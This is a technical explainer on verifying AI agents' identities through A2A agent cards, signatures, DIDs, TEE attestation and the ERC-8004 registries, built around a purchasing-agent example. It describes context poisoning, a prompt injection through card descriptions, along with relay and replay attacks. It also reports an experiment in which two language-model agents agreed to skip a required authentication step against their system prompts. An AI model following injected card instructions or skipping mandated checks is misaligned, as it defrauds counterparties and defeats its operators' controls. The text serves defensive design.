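An agent card must include a name, description, version, interfaces, capabilities, input and output formats, and skills. The provider, login requirements and signatures are optional. The card has no standard field for a DID, a model or a measurement, though developers can add information through extensions. The spending limit appears only in the description, where the operator can write anything.

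Agent cards are still uncommon, and many are faulty. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), a survey from August, found 65 organisations that publish a card, but a client following the standard can read the cards of only ten.

### Signing the card

Someone could replace a card or change the address in it as it travels from the server to the client. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In "shadowing", a fake card copies a trusted one except for the address, so the client sends its tasks to the attacker. In "context poisoning", a form of prompt injection, the card's descriptions contain instructions aimed at the client's language model.

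A signature can reveal that someone has changed the card since its author signed it. But two JSON files can have the same content and different hashes, because JSON allows spaces and fields in any order. A2A therefore has both sides convert the card to a canonical form first. For example,

`{ "version": "3.2.0", "name": "Purchasing Agent" }`

becomes

`{"name":"Purchasing Agent","version":"3.2.0"}`.

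The signer leaves out optional fields that hold default values and the "signatures" field, since a signature can't cover itself. It writes a short header naming the signing algorithm and the key. It then encodes the header and the card as text, joins them with a full stop and signs the result. The output is a JSON Web Signature (JWS), a common format for signed data. The client repeats the conversion and checks the signature with the public key.

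The client still has to get the public key. The header must contain a key ID and may contain a "jku", a web address where the client can download the key. Because the card's writer chooses that address, an attacker can write a card in the manufacturer's name, sign it with a new key and link to the matching public key, and the signature will be valid. The signature protects the supplier only if the supplier has another reason to believe the key is the manufacturer's. The supplier may have received the key when the two firms signed a contract, or it may take the key from a DID document it already trusts.

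The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows clients to keep their own store of trusted keys. Zeph, a software package that includes an A2A client, takes keys only from such a store and never from the address in the card, partly because an attacker could use that address to make the client contact servers the attacker chooses. Zeph ignores signatures unless the operator turns on signature checks. According to its documentation, nobody has yet tested its canonical form against a card signed with the official A2A software.

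Signing is optional in the protocol too. The specification recommends, but does not require, that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In the agent framework AG2, developers have to switch on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. Ghumare considers client-side verification the most important security step for developers, but adds that they must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key, even if the signature is valid. A valid signature also does not prevent context poisoning by the signer itself.

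### Can an issuer check the claims?

A signed card can still contain exaggerated claims. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave in which a malicious agent won tasks by overstating its abilities in its card, without breaking any identity check. In the system the paper proposes, also called AgentDID, issuers examine an agent's claims and sign credentials for the ones they confirm.

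The agent's controller, which in the pump example would be the manufacturer, first creates two pairs of keys and registers a DID on a blockchain. The administrative key can change the DID document. The agent uses the operational key every day to sign messages, but that key can't replace the keys in the document. A thief who steals only the operational key can therefore impersonate the agent until the controller removes that key, but can't lock the controller out.

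The agent then asks issuers for three kinds of credentials. For a provenance credential, the issuer confirms who controls the agent. It can do this by finding the controller's DID on a website with verified ownership and obtaining a signed statement from the controller. For a capability credential, the issuer sends test queries to the agent's tools and runs standard benchmarks. A sample credential lists a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a test of general agent skills, and separate scores for tasks such as planning and web shopping. For a compliance credential, a suitably qualified issuer checks whether the agent follows the relevant rules, such as data protection law.

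As part of the provenance check, the issuer tests which base model the agent uses. It sends the agent a new prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's developer builds into the model's text with a secret parameter and that anyone can detect with a public one. The test can work only for models whose developers add such a watermark, and it shows only which model answered the issuer at the time of the test. A dishonest host could send the issuer's prompt to the advertised model and use a cheaper one for customers. Xu and colleagues measured the cost and speed of their system, but not how reliably the watermark test catches a false claim.

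Credentials go out of date, so AgentDID adds two tests when agents meet. The first gives the agent a small task with a deadline, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing a hash with specified tools. The second has both agents hash their record of the conversation and compare the results, which reveals whether one of them has lost part of it. These tests are useful for checking that the agent is working, but they are much weaker evidence of which program is running, since a different program with the same tools and transcript would pass both.

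Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker has a negligible chance of making an honest verifier accept a false identity or state. The proof assumes that controllers and issuers do their jobs correctly, so it doesn't cover an issuer that takes a bribe. For the first test, the proof defines readiness as the behaviour a verifier can observe from outside, so an agent that secretly passes the task to another machine and returns the right answer in time would count as ready.

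Registering a DID took 15.37 seconds on average over 100 rounds, and most of that time was spent waiting for the blockchain to confirm it. The team used a test network, where transactions are free, so they estimated the price on the main Ethereum network from average prices in the year to November 2025. A registration used 58,238 units of gas, which Ethereum uses to charge for computation. At 4.88 billionths of an ether per unit and $3,121 per ether, that comes to about $0.88. A credential takes up 1.23 kilobytes.

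A full check took about 13.5 seconds. Identity took 6.5 seconds, mostly spent looking up identifiers on the blockchain, and the small task took about as long, mainly because of the language model. The time stayed roughly the same when the number of pairs checking each other at once rose from 1 to 50, though 50 pairs is a small test for a system that its designers want to extend to millions of agents. A 13.5-second delay hardly matters for an order of 400 pumps, but it would be a nuisance for an agent that compares prices from hundreds of shops.

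### Leaving the check to the language model

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin tested what happens when the agents' language models run the identity check themselves. They set up two organisations with two agents each. All four agents had DIDs on a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia. In each organisation, both agents proved their identities, and then one issued credentials to the other. The two agents that received credentials, one in each organisation, could then contact each other over A2A and present their credentials.

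Ordinary software tools created and checked the signatures, since a language model can't do this reliably. But the model decided which tool to use, what to send and what to do next, following steps in its system prompt. The team gave the model this control because it can interpret credentials written in ordinary language, and because doing so made the procedure easy to adapt.

The experiment covered issuing credentials in two organisations, the first using the LangChain agent framework and the second using AutoGen, and authentication between them. For each model, the team ran the issuing procedure 100 times in each organisation and the authentication procedure 10 times. The paper refers to five OpenAI models but names four (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and a smaller version of each). Four models would make 840 runs.

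Success rates varied widely. With GPT-4.1, the agents nearly always completed the AutoGen and cross-organisation procedures, but they often failed at the LangChain procedure, although the instructions were largely the same. Some forgot data they had received and asked for it again. Others authenticated each other successfully and then waited indefinitely. In several runs, a model misspelled or dropped a field when passing on a credential, which invalidated the signature. These failures were safe because the agents stopped without accepting anything false.

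One run failed more dangerously. An agent did not authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that checking only one side was enough. The issuer then went ahead with the credential, although the system prompts required both sides to prove their identities.

Nobody was trying to cause the one such case in about 840 runs, whereas a fraudster would keep proposing shortcuts until an agent agreed to one. The 40 runs between organisations, which most resemble the pump order, are too few to rule out a serious problem. Even with no security failures in those runs, the true rate could be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones would probably finish the procedure more often, but they would still be able to skip a step.

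Having ordinary code enforce the steps would fix this. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to do so for credential exchange, while the model would still start conversations, decide which credentials to share and interpret their contents. This would also save time, since looking up the DIDs and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time. For simplicity, the prototype also kept the agents' private keys in ordinary files, which left them exposed to the host.

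### Showing only part of a card

A manufacturer may not want every visitor to see all of its agent's skills, because a list of the parts it buys could reveal to a competitor what it is building. A2A therefore lets the agent show a fuller version of its card, called the extended card, only to clients that have logged in. The agent may give different clients different versions. But if an outside party, such as the software's publisher, has signed the full card, deleting a field from it invalidates the signature.

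IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft proposal, gets around this with selective disclosure. The issuer adds a random number, called a salt, to each field that the agent may hide, and hashes the two together. It then signs the list of hashes instead of the fields. To reveal a field, the agent sends the field and its salt along with the signed list. The supplier hashes them and checks that the result is on the list. The agent can also sign the presentation with its own key, so that someone who copies the card can't use it.

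Suppose the purchasing agent's card hides its skills, contact address and €5,000 spending limit. The agent can reveal the limit to the pump supplier and keep the other two fields hidden. If the hashes weren't salted, the supplier could guess the hidden values by hashing likely ones, such as "buys titanium tubing", until one matched.

Selective disclosure also lets an agent hide unfavourable facts. If a card lists both a good benchmark score and a bad one, the agent can show only the good one. A supplier that cares about a particular fact has to ask for it specifically and treat a refusal as a warning. The draft also relies on an agent registry, a trusted service that issues the cards, so the supplier has to assess the registry too.

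### The cost of using one name everywhere

Suppliers can recognise the agent even if it hides some fields. If the manufacturer uses the same DID with twenty suppliers, the suppliers can compare records and find out what it asked each of them for, how much it ordered and when. Showing each supplier different fields doesn't prevent this, because the signed list of hashes stays the same and uniquely identifies the card. To avoid being recognised, the agent needs a separately issued card for each supplier, with new salts and a different key.

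The choice of DID method also affects privacy. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues point out that a DID document contains no personal or company details, which makes it suitable for a public ledger, but its service address may include the company's domain, as a did:web identifier always does. With did:web, the manufacturer's server can also record who looks up the document, so the manufacturer may learn that a supplier is checking it. A supplier with its own copy of a ledger can look up keys without anyone noticing, but the ledger keeps a lasting public record of every key change.

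Using a different DID for each supplier would make the agent harder to track. This is free with did:key, while registering a thousand identifiers on Ethereum would cost about $880 at AgentDID's estimated price. The larger drawback is that each new identifier starts without a history. A supplier considering 30 days' credit wants to know whether the agent's earlier orders were paid for. Systems such as ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for agent registries, collect feedback under one lasting identifier for this purpose. The manufacturer could still use a new DID with each supplier and show each one a credential from its credit insurer, but the insurer would then know all the DIDs.

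## How is the attested program tied to the identifier and the card?

The purchasing agent has a quote, a DID and a card, but so far nothing shows that they belong to the same program. The host could obtain a genuine quote from an unaltered copy of the program and then place the order with an altered copy under the manufacturer's DID. To prevent this, the program creates a key inside the TEE, and the quote, the DID document and the card all refer to that key.

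### Declaring a TEE and proving one

AgentVault, a set of tools for publishing and finding agents, lets developers add a field called "teeDetails" to an agent's card. The field has to name the type of TEE. It can also include a description, a public key and an address where clients may be able to get attestation evidence. The purchasing agent's entry could be as short as this:

```
"teeDetails": { "type": "Intel TDX" }
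```

Clients can search AgentVault's registry for agents with a TEE, but the search returns every card that contains the TEE field, regardless of its contents. AgentVault's own client software doesn't check the attestation evidence, and the public key on the card is only informational. A host with an ordinary server can therefore write "Intel TDX" on its card and appear in the results. AgentVault acknowledges this and leaves verification to each client because every type of TEE has its own attestation procedure.

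Signing the card wouldn't fix the problem, because an operator can sign a false claim. The supplier can still use the field to narrow a search to agents that claim to run in a TEE, and then ask each one for a quote.

### Connecting the key, the quote, the DID and the card

For the purchasing agent, the connection takes four steps.

1. The program starts inside the TEE and generates a key pair. The private key never leaves the TEE.
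2. The program hashes the public key together with the agent's DID, puts the result in the report data and obtains a quote.
3. The manufacturer checks the quote and adds the public key to the agent's DID document.
4. The program signs its card with the private key and includes an address where clients can request a quote.

A2A has no standard field for that address, but a developer could add one through an extension:

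```
"extensions": [{
  "uri": "https://manufacturer.example/ext/attestation/v1",
  "params": {
    "did": "did:web:manufacturer.example:purchasing",
    "key": "did:web:manufacturer.example:purchasing#orders",
    "teeType": "Intel TDX",
    "quoteEndpoint": "https://agents.manufacturer.example/quote"
  }
}]
```

The address must provide a new quote each time, because a stored file can't contain a nonce that the supplier has only just chosen.

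The supplier needs to check that the quote contains the DID and that the DID document contains the key. If the quote didn't include the DID, a fraudster could copy the purchasing agent's public key into the document of a different DID and present the agent's quotes as their own. If the supplier didn't look for the key in the DID document, anyone could rent a TDX server, run the published program and configure it to claim the manufacturer's DID.

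Microsoft's *ADR 0010* (2026), a design proposal for the company's AgentMesh software, gives an exact formula for the report data:

D = SHA-256(label ‖ len(DID) ‖ DID ‖ len(c) ‖ c ‖ nonce ‖ SHA-256(public key))

"label" is fixed text that identifies the format, c is the name of this challenge, and "len" is the length of the item that follows, written in two bytes. Without the lengths, a DID ending in "1" followed by the challenge "23" would produce the same bytes as a DID ending in "12" followed by the challenge "3". The 32-byte result fits in the 64-byte report data field. Because the nonce is part of the hash, the program has to compute a new hash and obtain a new quote for every check.

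The signature on the card is only as trustworthy as the program that makes it. If the program signs any card the host gives it at startup, the host can still change the address or the list of skills. A careful developer would have the program build the card from settings that the measurement covers.

### The supplier's full check

Before it starts, the supplier needs the agent's DID from a source it trusts, such as a contract or the credit insurer's credential. It also needs the reference value for the published release. It then goes through these steps:

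1. Open an encrypted connection to the agent and fetch its card.
2. Resolve the trusted DID and take the public key from the DID document, ignoring any key or key address in the card.
3. Check the card's signature with that key.
4. Send a new nonce and receive a quote.
5. Check the quote's signature, certificate chain and patch level, and confirm that debugging is off.
6. Compare the measurements with the reference values.
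7. Compute the expected report data from the DID, the nonce, the public key and a value that identifies this connection, and compare it with the quote.
8. Accept an order only if it has a valid signature from the same key.

The toy hash rule from the earlier example, R_new = (7 × R_old + d) mod 100, can illustrate this. The reference measurement is again 62. For the report data, the example uses 21 for the DID, 58 for the supplier's nonce, 34 for the agent's public key and 46 for the connection.

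| Item added | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DID, 21 | 7 × 0 + 21 = 21 | 21 |
| Nonce, 58 | 7 × 21 + 58 = 205 | 5 |
| Public key, 34 | 7 × 5 + 34 = 69 | 69 |
| Connection, 46 | 7 × 69 + 46 = 529 | 29 |

The supplier expects a quote with a measurement of 62 and report data of 29. The honest agent's quote contains both numbers and passes. Four dishonest attempts fail:

| Attempt | Measurement in the quote | Report data in the quote | Report data the supplier expects |
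|---|---|---|---|
| Raised spending limit | 7 | 29 | 29 |
| Last week's quote | 62 | 68 | 29 |
| Key made outside the TEE | 62 | 29 | 51 |
| Quote relayed from another machine | 62 | 55 | 29 |

The host has raised the limit to €500,000, which changes the measurement to 7, the wrong value. The report data still matches, but an altered program can put any bytes in that field, so the supplier has to confirm the measurement before relying on the report data.

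The verifier also has to compare the measurement with a specific expected value. Cantina published an audit finding about a program that checks quotes from AWS Nitro. A Nitro enclave started in debug mode reports measurements that are all zeros. Those zeros have the right length and pass the program's checks, so a developer who only confirms that measurements are present could accept a machine whose operator can look inside.

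**Replayed quote.** In last week's quote, the nonce counted as 13 and the connection as 90, which gives report data of 68.

The host generates its own key outside the TEE, with the value 80, and lists it in the DID document to sign orders itself. Nothing prevents this, because the manufacturer controls the document. For that key, the supplier expects report data of 51, which doesn't match the 29 in the honest program's quote, because that quote covers key 34.

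This test works only if the program never attests to a key from outside. If the host can import a key into the running program, the program will hash that key and produce a matching quote, and the measurement will still be 62. Whoever reviews the source code needs to check how the program gets its keys.

### Why the quote has to match the connection

In the relay case, the host runs two machines. The supplier connects to an altered program on an ordinary server. That program passes the supplier's nonce to an unaltered copy in a TEE and returns the copy's quote. The measurement, nonce, DID and key are all genuine. If the report data left out the connection, its value would be 69 on both sides, and the supplier would accept the quote.

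The altered program can't sign an order with the unaltered copy's key, so requiring a signature on every order limits the damage. But the altered program can still read everything the supplier sends, including prices and bank details. Many protocols check identity only when a connection opens, then treat everything that arrives over it as coming from the same party. With those protocols, the altered program can send the rest of the messages itself.

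The connection value closes this gap. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, lets the two ends of a connection derive a shared value from its secret keys, and this value is different for every connection. Suppose the value is 46 for the supplier's connection to the ordinary server and 72 for the server's connection to the TEE. The honest program uses 72, the value for its own connection, so its report data is 7 × 69 + 72 = 555, which reduces to 55, but the supplier expects 29. If the server instead forwarded the encrypted traffic without decrypting it, the values would match, but the server couldn't read or change anything.

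Microsoft says its formula prevents relay attacks, although the formula includes no connection value. The formula stops a relay from signing messages as the agent, but it doesn't show that the encrypted connection ends inside the TEE. Secret Network shows this by putting the fingerprint of the machine's web certificate in the report data, provided the certificate's private key stays inside the TEE.

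The IETF working group SEAT is developing a standard way to combine attestation with TLS. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), a draft written for the group, lists what a solution should achieve but leaves the design open. According to the draft, every use it describes requires the attestation to be tied to the connection. It cites CVE-2026-33697, a serious vulnerability that attackers could exploit because this tie was missing.

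The draft also says attestation should add to ordinary authentication, not replace it. In a "diversion" attack, someone redirects a connection to a different machine that can also produce valid evidence. If a fraudster redirected the connection to a rented server, the supplier would notice because that server's key wouldn't be in the manufacturer's DID document. To guard against diversion, Mihalcea proposes adding the machine's identifier, assigned by the infrastructure provider, to the evidence.

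A connection may stay open for days, and an agent's model, tools and instructions can change in that time while its program file stays the same. The draft therefore proposes that agents present new evidence, tied to the existing connection, before high-impact actions such as payments. This evidence should cover the agent's current permissions and policy settings. The manufacturer's agent could provide it just before ordering the 400 pumps. A short gap would remain between the check and the order. According to the draft, no current system can guarantee that every configuration change follows an agreed policy.

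More checks also expose more information. A quote can contain enough detail about a machine to recognise it across connections, and whenever a company asks an outside verifier to check a quote, the verifier learns which companies are dealing with each other.

### Microsoft's proposed keystore

AgentMesh gives agents DIDs with Ed25519 keys, a common type of signing key. Microsoft points out that these DIDs don't show where an agent is running or how well its machine protects the key. Operators may keep the key in a file or an environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts. Someone who breaks into the machine can copy the key and use it anywhere else to produce valid signatures and act with the agent's authority.

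The proposal, dated April 2026, would add a keystore that obtains the agent's key through a TEE. It starts with AMD SEV-SNP on Microsoft's Azure cloud and would add Intel TDX and other clouds later. Each key has one of three origins:

- **"skr"**, for secure key release. Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's key storage service, holds the private key and sends it to the virtual machine after Azure's attestation service has approved the machine's evidence.
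- **"tee_generated"**. The program creates the key inside the TEE, as in the purchasing example.
- **"local"**. The key is an ordinary software key and earns the agent no additional trust.

Microsoft prefers "skr" for production use on Azure, but says "tee_generated" gives the strongest assurance about where the key is. With "skr", an agent can get the same key back after a restart, so the DID document doesn't have to change. But the key also exists outside the TEE, so the supplier has to trust the vault and its rules for releasing keys. If the manufacturer sets those rules, it could let an altered version of the program receive the key too. A key created in the TEE avoids this, but someone has to register each new one.

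Attestation would remain optional. Operators could require a TEE-protected key and current patches for sensitive actions, such as payments, and let other agents continue using local keys. The main danger is that the software might silently load a local key and carry on if the attestation service is unavailable when an agent starts. The proposal therefore requires the agent to stop if its operator has made attestation mandatory, and to log any downgrade. AgentMesh limits its handshake to 200 milliseconds, and the proposal would store attestation results for reuse. A supplier that wants new evidence for every order would have to configure its software to request it.

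### Identity on a blockchain: ERC-8004

So far, the supplier has known which DID to look for. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for finding and judging agents that the supplier has never dealt with. It uses smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) to keep public registries that no single company controls. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote it, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy. The standard is still a draft and has changed considerably since the first version.

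The identity registry gives each agent a token of the type used for NFTs, the tradable digital items. The token's number, the blockchain and the registry's address together form the agent's global identifier. The token links to a registration file, which for the purchasing agent might include these fields:

```
{
  "name": "Purchasing Agent",
  "services": [
    { "name": "A2A",
      "endpoint": "https://agents.manufacturer.example/a2a/v1" },
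    { "name": "DID",
      "endpoint": "did:web:manufacturer.example:purchasing" }
  ],
  "registrations": [
    { "agentId": 4117,
      "agentRegistry": "eip155:8453:0x8004A169..." }
  ],
  "supportedTrust": ["reputation", "tee-attestation"]
}
```

The "tee-attestation" in the last line is a declaration that anyone can write, much like AgentVault's "teeDetails". According to the draft published by Ethereum, the registry can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

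The registry also accepts any DID in the file, whether or not the agent's owner controls it. Pinata, a file-hosting company, describes an optional test for web addresses, in which the owner puts a file naming the agent's registration on the domain and a client compares the two. This shows that the same party controls the domain and the registration, but not what program is running there. An owner can also assign the agent a separate wallet, whose key must sign to approve the assignment. That key could be one made inside a TEE, but the signature alone doesn't show where the key is.

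A registration is weak evidence that a working agent exists. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 173,473 agent registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service. More than half of the registrations on Ethereum had no file at all.

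### Ratings from anyone

The reputation registry stores feedback. Any account except those of the agent's owner and operators can submit a number, up to two tags identifying what the number measures, and a link to a longer file, which can include proof of payment. An earlier draft required the agent to authorise each reviewer in advance, but the deployed version does not.

The number can be almost anything. Xiong and colleagues found ratings from 0 to 5, ratings from 0 to 100, yes-or-no answers and revenues in dollars, all stored in the same field. If someone averages them without filtering, one reviewer can choose the result. For an agent with n ratings and an average of m, a single new rating of

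v = (n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. Suppose the purchasing agent has nine ratings with an average of 40. A friend of the manufacturer who wants an average of 95 submits 10 × 95 − 9 × 40 = 590, and the contract accepts it.

Under the standard, clients should choose reviewers they trust and not rely on unfiltered averages. That protects a supplier that recognises some of the reviewers, but fake accounts are cheap. The median manipulation cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Xiong and colleagues classified 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated groups of fake identities. When they removed those reviewers' feedback, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback left. A supplier deciding whether to offer 30 days' credit shouldn't rely on these scores unless they come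 from reviewers it knows or include proof of a real purchase.

### The missing validation registry

ERC-8004's validation registry would record TEE checks. The agent's owner sends a request that names a validator and includes a hash of the evidence. The validator examines the evidence and posts a score from 0 to 100, with an optional link to its report and a tag for the type of check. Marlin, a company that offers TEE machines, describes the same process for attesting an agent's work. For the purchasing agent, a validator could check the quote and post a score of 100 with the tag "tee".

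As in the passport model, one check would serve every supplier, but they would all have to trust the validator that the agent's owner picked. The entry also wouldn't contain the supplier's nonce or connection value. It could show that a particular key passed a check on a particular day, but the supplier would still need to confirm that it was talking to the key's holder.

The validation registry is not yet in regular use, though the identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026. In April, QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the validation registry only on test networks, while a working group was settling how TEE attestation should work. Xiong and colleagues, whose data run to 13 May, found no validation registry on the three main networks they examined. In June, the project's official code repository added addresses for 0G, another blockchain.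 According to 0G Labs (2026), these covered only the identity and reputation registries. Singh reported in September that the developers had withdrawn the validation registry to rework it with TEE specialists. By then, the other two registries were on more than twenty networks.

An agent registered under ERC-8004 can declare "tee-attestation" today, but the standard has no official place on a main network to record that anyone has verified the claim. Developers have to use a separate service or ask the agent directly for an attestation quote.

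### What it costs to check a quote on a blockchain

A pump supplier can check attestation quotes on its own computer for almost nothing. But a smart contract can act on the result automatically only if the result is on the blockchain. One participant in the discussion of *ERC-8004* gives the example of a contract that holds a client's payment and releases it when the agent proves that it did the job in a TEE.

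The 2025 draft called for a contract to check such proofs itself. The contract has to verify the whole certificate chain, and every node on the blockchain repeats the work. The contract also needs Intel's certificates and patch data. Automata Network's *DCAP* describes contracts that check Intel quotes using a shared copy of this data on the blockchain.

According to Automata Network, a full check of an Intel quote uses about 4 million gas. Espresso Systems' *ZK Attestation Verification* gives a figure of about 63 million for an AWS Nitro document when the contract hasn't already verified any of the certificates. At the average Ethereum prices Xu and colleagues used for AgentDID, the Intel check would cost about $61 and the Nitro check about $960, though other networks can be much cheaper. Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade in December 2025 limited a single transaction to about 16.8 million gas, so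 this Nitro check no longer fits in one.

Zero-knowledge proofs reduce the cost of checking a quote in a smart contract. Someone checks the quote on an ordinary computer and produces a short proof that the check was done correctly, and the contract checks only that proof.

| Type of evidence | Full check by the contract | Check of a zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Intel quote | About 4 million gas | About 300,000 gas |
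| AWS Nitro document | About 63 million gas | About 260,000 gas |

At the same prices, checking either proof would cost between $4 and $5. Automata Network says producing a proof for an Intel quote takes two to five minutes, which is too slow to repeat for every message.

With a TEE key registry, a contract checks the quote only once and records the agent's public key along with the measurement. After that, it only has to verify ordinary signatures from the key, which costs a few thousand gas for the signature types that Ethereum supports directly. ERC-8004 doesn't include such a registry, but *Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* (2026) proposes one for the servers that manage keys for digital identity wallets. A new server produces attestation evidence, and verifiers check it off-chain and create a zero-knowledge proof, which keeps the full evidence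 private. A contract admits the server if the proof is valid.

A key can stay on record after its machine has fallen behind on patches, because the contract doesn't detect the change, so entries need an expiry date or regular rechecks. A contract can also accept a forged quote if someone has extracted the hardware's signing key. Researchers demonstrated this against Automata's contract on a test network in 2025, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

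### Objections to ERC-8004

In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one critic argued that the standard registers service addresses rather than agents, because it doesn't define an agent or test whether one is at the address. The critic made the same complaint about A2A. The criticism is a fair description of the identity registry, where the purchasing program's registration would look the same if a simple script or a clerk typing replies were at the address.

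A later reply agreed that the difference matters, because an agent that makes financial decisions needs evidence of its authority as well as its reliability. It suggested leaving the registries simple and adding separate standards for what an agent may do and on whose behalf. That seems reasonable for the pump order, where the supplier can get evidence of authority from a credential instead of the registry.

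Another developer objected that neither A2A nor ERC-8004 includes the language model in what the agent signs, even though changing the model can greatly change the agent's behavior. Someone in the thread replied that a service whose value depends on a particular model should choose a validation method that covers the model, and that other services can rely on reputation. The validator is then responsible for checking the model. A TEE check that measures only the connecting code would not detect a change of model at an outside provider, and a score of 100 in the registry wouldn't show whether the check covered the model.

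In 2026, a contributor named maceip proposed that each validation specify exactly what it covers. The validator would hash together the person or firm that gave the authority, the agent's identifier, the code measurement, the policy in force, a reference to the authorisation and data to prevent reuse. Other contributors supported the idea but acknowledged that their existing systems did not prove which code had run. One of them, who runs a service that judges whether a proposed trade is sensible, also asked for a label showing the kind of check. Without it, a program reading the registry might average a 78 for sound judgement with a 100 for a valid attestation quote.

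## What happens when the agent is updated, moved, sold or compromised?

The supplier checks the purchasing agent against a measurement, and almost any update changes that measurement. The agent's DID, by contrast, should stay the same for years so that the supplier can look up how earlier orders went. *Governable Individuals* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning, argues that a bare identifier survives every change because it certifies nothing about what it names. An attestation certifies the program that passed the check, so it no longer applies to an agent that has since learned or changed.

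### One update under three kinds of name

Suppose the manufacturer installs release 3.3.0 of the purchasing program, which has a newer language model and a rewritten system prompt but the same code for enforcing the €5,000 limit. In the toy example, the firmware and operating system left 11 in the register, and the settings file brought it to 62. If that file also contains the prompt and the model's name, the new version has a different hash, say 51. The calculation is then 7 × 11 + 51 = 128, and the register keeps the last two digits, 28.

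**Some systems name an agent by the hash of its configuration**, much as VET uses the hash of a document describing the agent. When the configuration changes, agent 62 disappears and agent 28 takes its place. The supplier can be sure that this is not the configuration it reviewed, but agent 28 has no order history and no credential from the insurer. In dstack, the open-source TEE software that Phala uses, even making the logs public produces a new configuration hash, according to Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS*. By default, dstack therefore sets an application's ID to the hash of its first configuration, keeps that ID through later updates, and measures the current configuration separately, according to zkSecurity's security audit *Phala dstack* (2025).

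The manufacturer can update the agent's code and keep the same DID. *SoulAuth* (2026) points out that a DID can even stay the same when its keys change. The order history and the insurer's credential carry over, and the supplier can conclude that whoever controls the DID vouches for the new release. But the supplier can't tell from the DID whether the spending limit still exists. A host that raised the limit would also produce an unfamiliar number, so the supplier needs the publisher or a reviewer to confirm that 28 belongs to release 3.3.0.

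*Remote Attestation Protocol*, a design for moving an agent's identity functions into a TEE, would measure only the code that handles keys and the rules for using tools. It leaves out prompts and model weights because they change too often. If the measured settings file contains only the limit, the register holds 62 before and after the update. The supplier can then conclude, without a new review, that the same code still guards the key and enforces the limit. But it learns nothing about the new model, which could order the wrong part every day as long as each order stayed below the limit.

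Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) favour measuring more. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, their draft from two companies and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, would add a hash of the system prompts and safety filters to the evidence. The weights can exceed 100 gigabytes and would take too long to hash at startup, so the draft proposes checking them during decryption instead. Measuring the stable core is enough for a supplier that relies only on the spending limit, but people who submit a dispute to an AI arbitrator would want to know that its prompt hadn't changed.

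### Keeping the key through an update

Release 3.3.0 needs the signing key that release 3.2.0 created inside the TEE. Intel SGX lets a program save secrets by "sealing" them, or encrypting them with a key that the processor derives from a secret built into the chip. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) describes two options. A program can seal data to its exact measurement, but then updated versions can't read it. It can instead seal data to the publisher's signing identity, which lets the publisher's later releases read it. A later release could be written to copy the key, so the supplier has to trust the publisher's future releases too.

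Either option ties the data to one processor. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) notes that another machine can't decrypt it, even if it runs identical code.

The old program can also pass the key to the new one. In *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018), programs give a key only to identical code, so the developer has to build an exception for upgrades into the first version. The exception should require additional approvals, for example from senior managers. *Keys in the Clouds* (2018) would have each user approve the upgrade, so that an operator can't quietly install a program that protects users' keys less well. This suits a password store but would be impractical for a purchasing agent that had to wait for a hundred suppliers to approve.

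dstack uses a key service, which runs in TEEs of its own. Phala describes what happens when a program starts:

1. The program starts without keys and obtains a quote that covers its configuration hash and the machine's ID.
2. The key service checks the quote against Intel's root certificate.
3. It looks up the configuration and the machine in a smart contract that lists the approved ones.
4. If it finds both, it sends the program its keys over an encrypted connection.

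The service derives an application's keys from a root key and the application's ID. Because the ID stays fixed, release 3.3.0 gets the same signing key as before. The DID document can stay as it is, as with Microsoft's key vault, but the supplier also has to trust the service. In the simplest version, every node of the service holds the root key, so one compromised node exposes the keys of every application. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that splits the root key, so an attacker would have to compromise several nodes to get it.

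A key that survives updates also lets the program read its old data, so the host can pass off an old record as the current one. Suppose the agent keeps an encrypted record of its monthly spending. The host could replace today's record, which shows €40,000, with last week's, which shows €10,000, and the agent would spend the difference again. Zhou and colleagues suggest including a counter in each record that only goes up, and rejecting any record with a lower number than the last. The program has to keep the latest number somewhere the host can't reset it.

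### Who approves the new code?

The owner of the smart contract decides which code may receive the key. If the manufacturer alone owns the contract, the supplier has to check the measurement again after every update, because a version without a spending limit could sign with the same key.

Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, with approval by two-thirds of them and a delay of 24 to 72 hours before a change takes effect. These safeguards are optional, and without them one administrator can change the list immediately.

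Lit Protocol, a key management project that uses dstack, has fewer safeguards. According to Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance*, two of four signers must approve a release, and there is no delay. Before approving, they are supposed to confirm that the hash comes from reviewed code, recompute it themselves and read the changes since the last release. This protects users from a single stolen key or dishonest employee. But users still depend on Lit, which controls the group of signers, and on Phala, which controls the separate list of approved operating systems.

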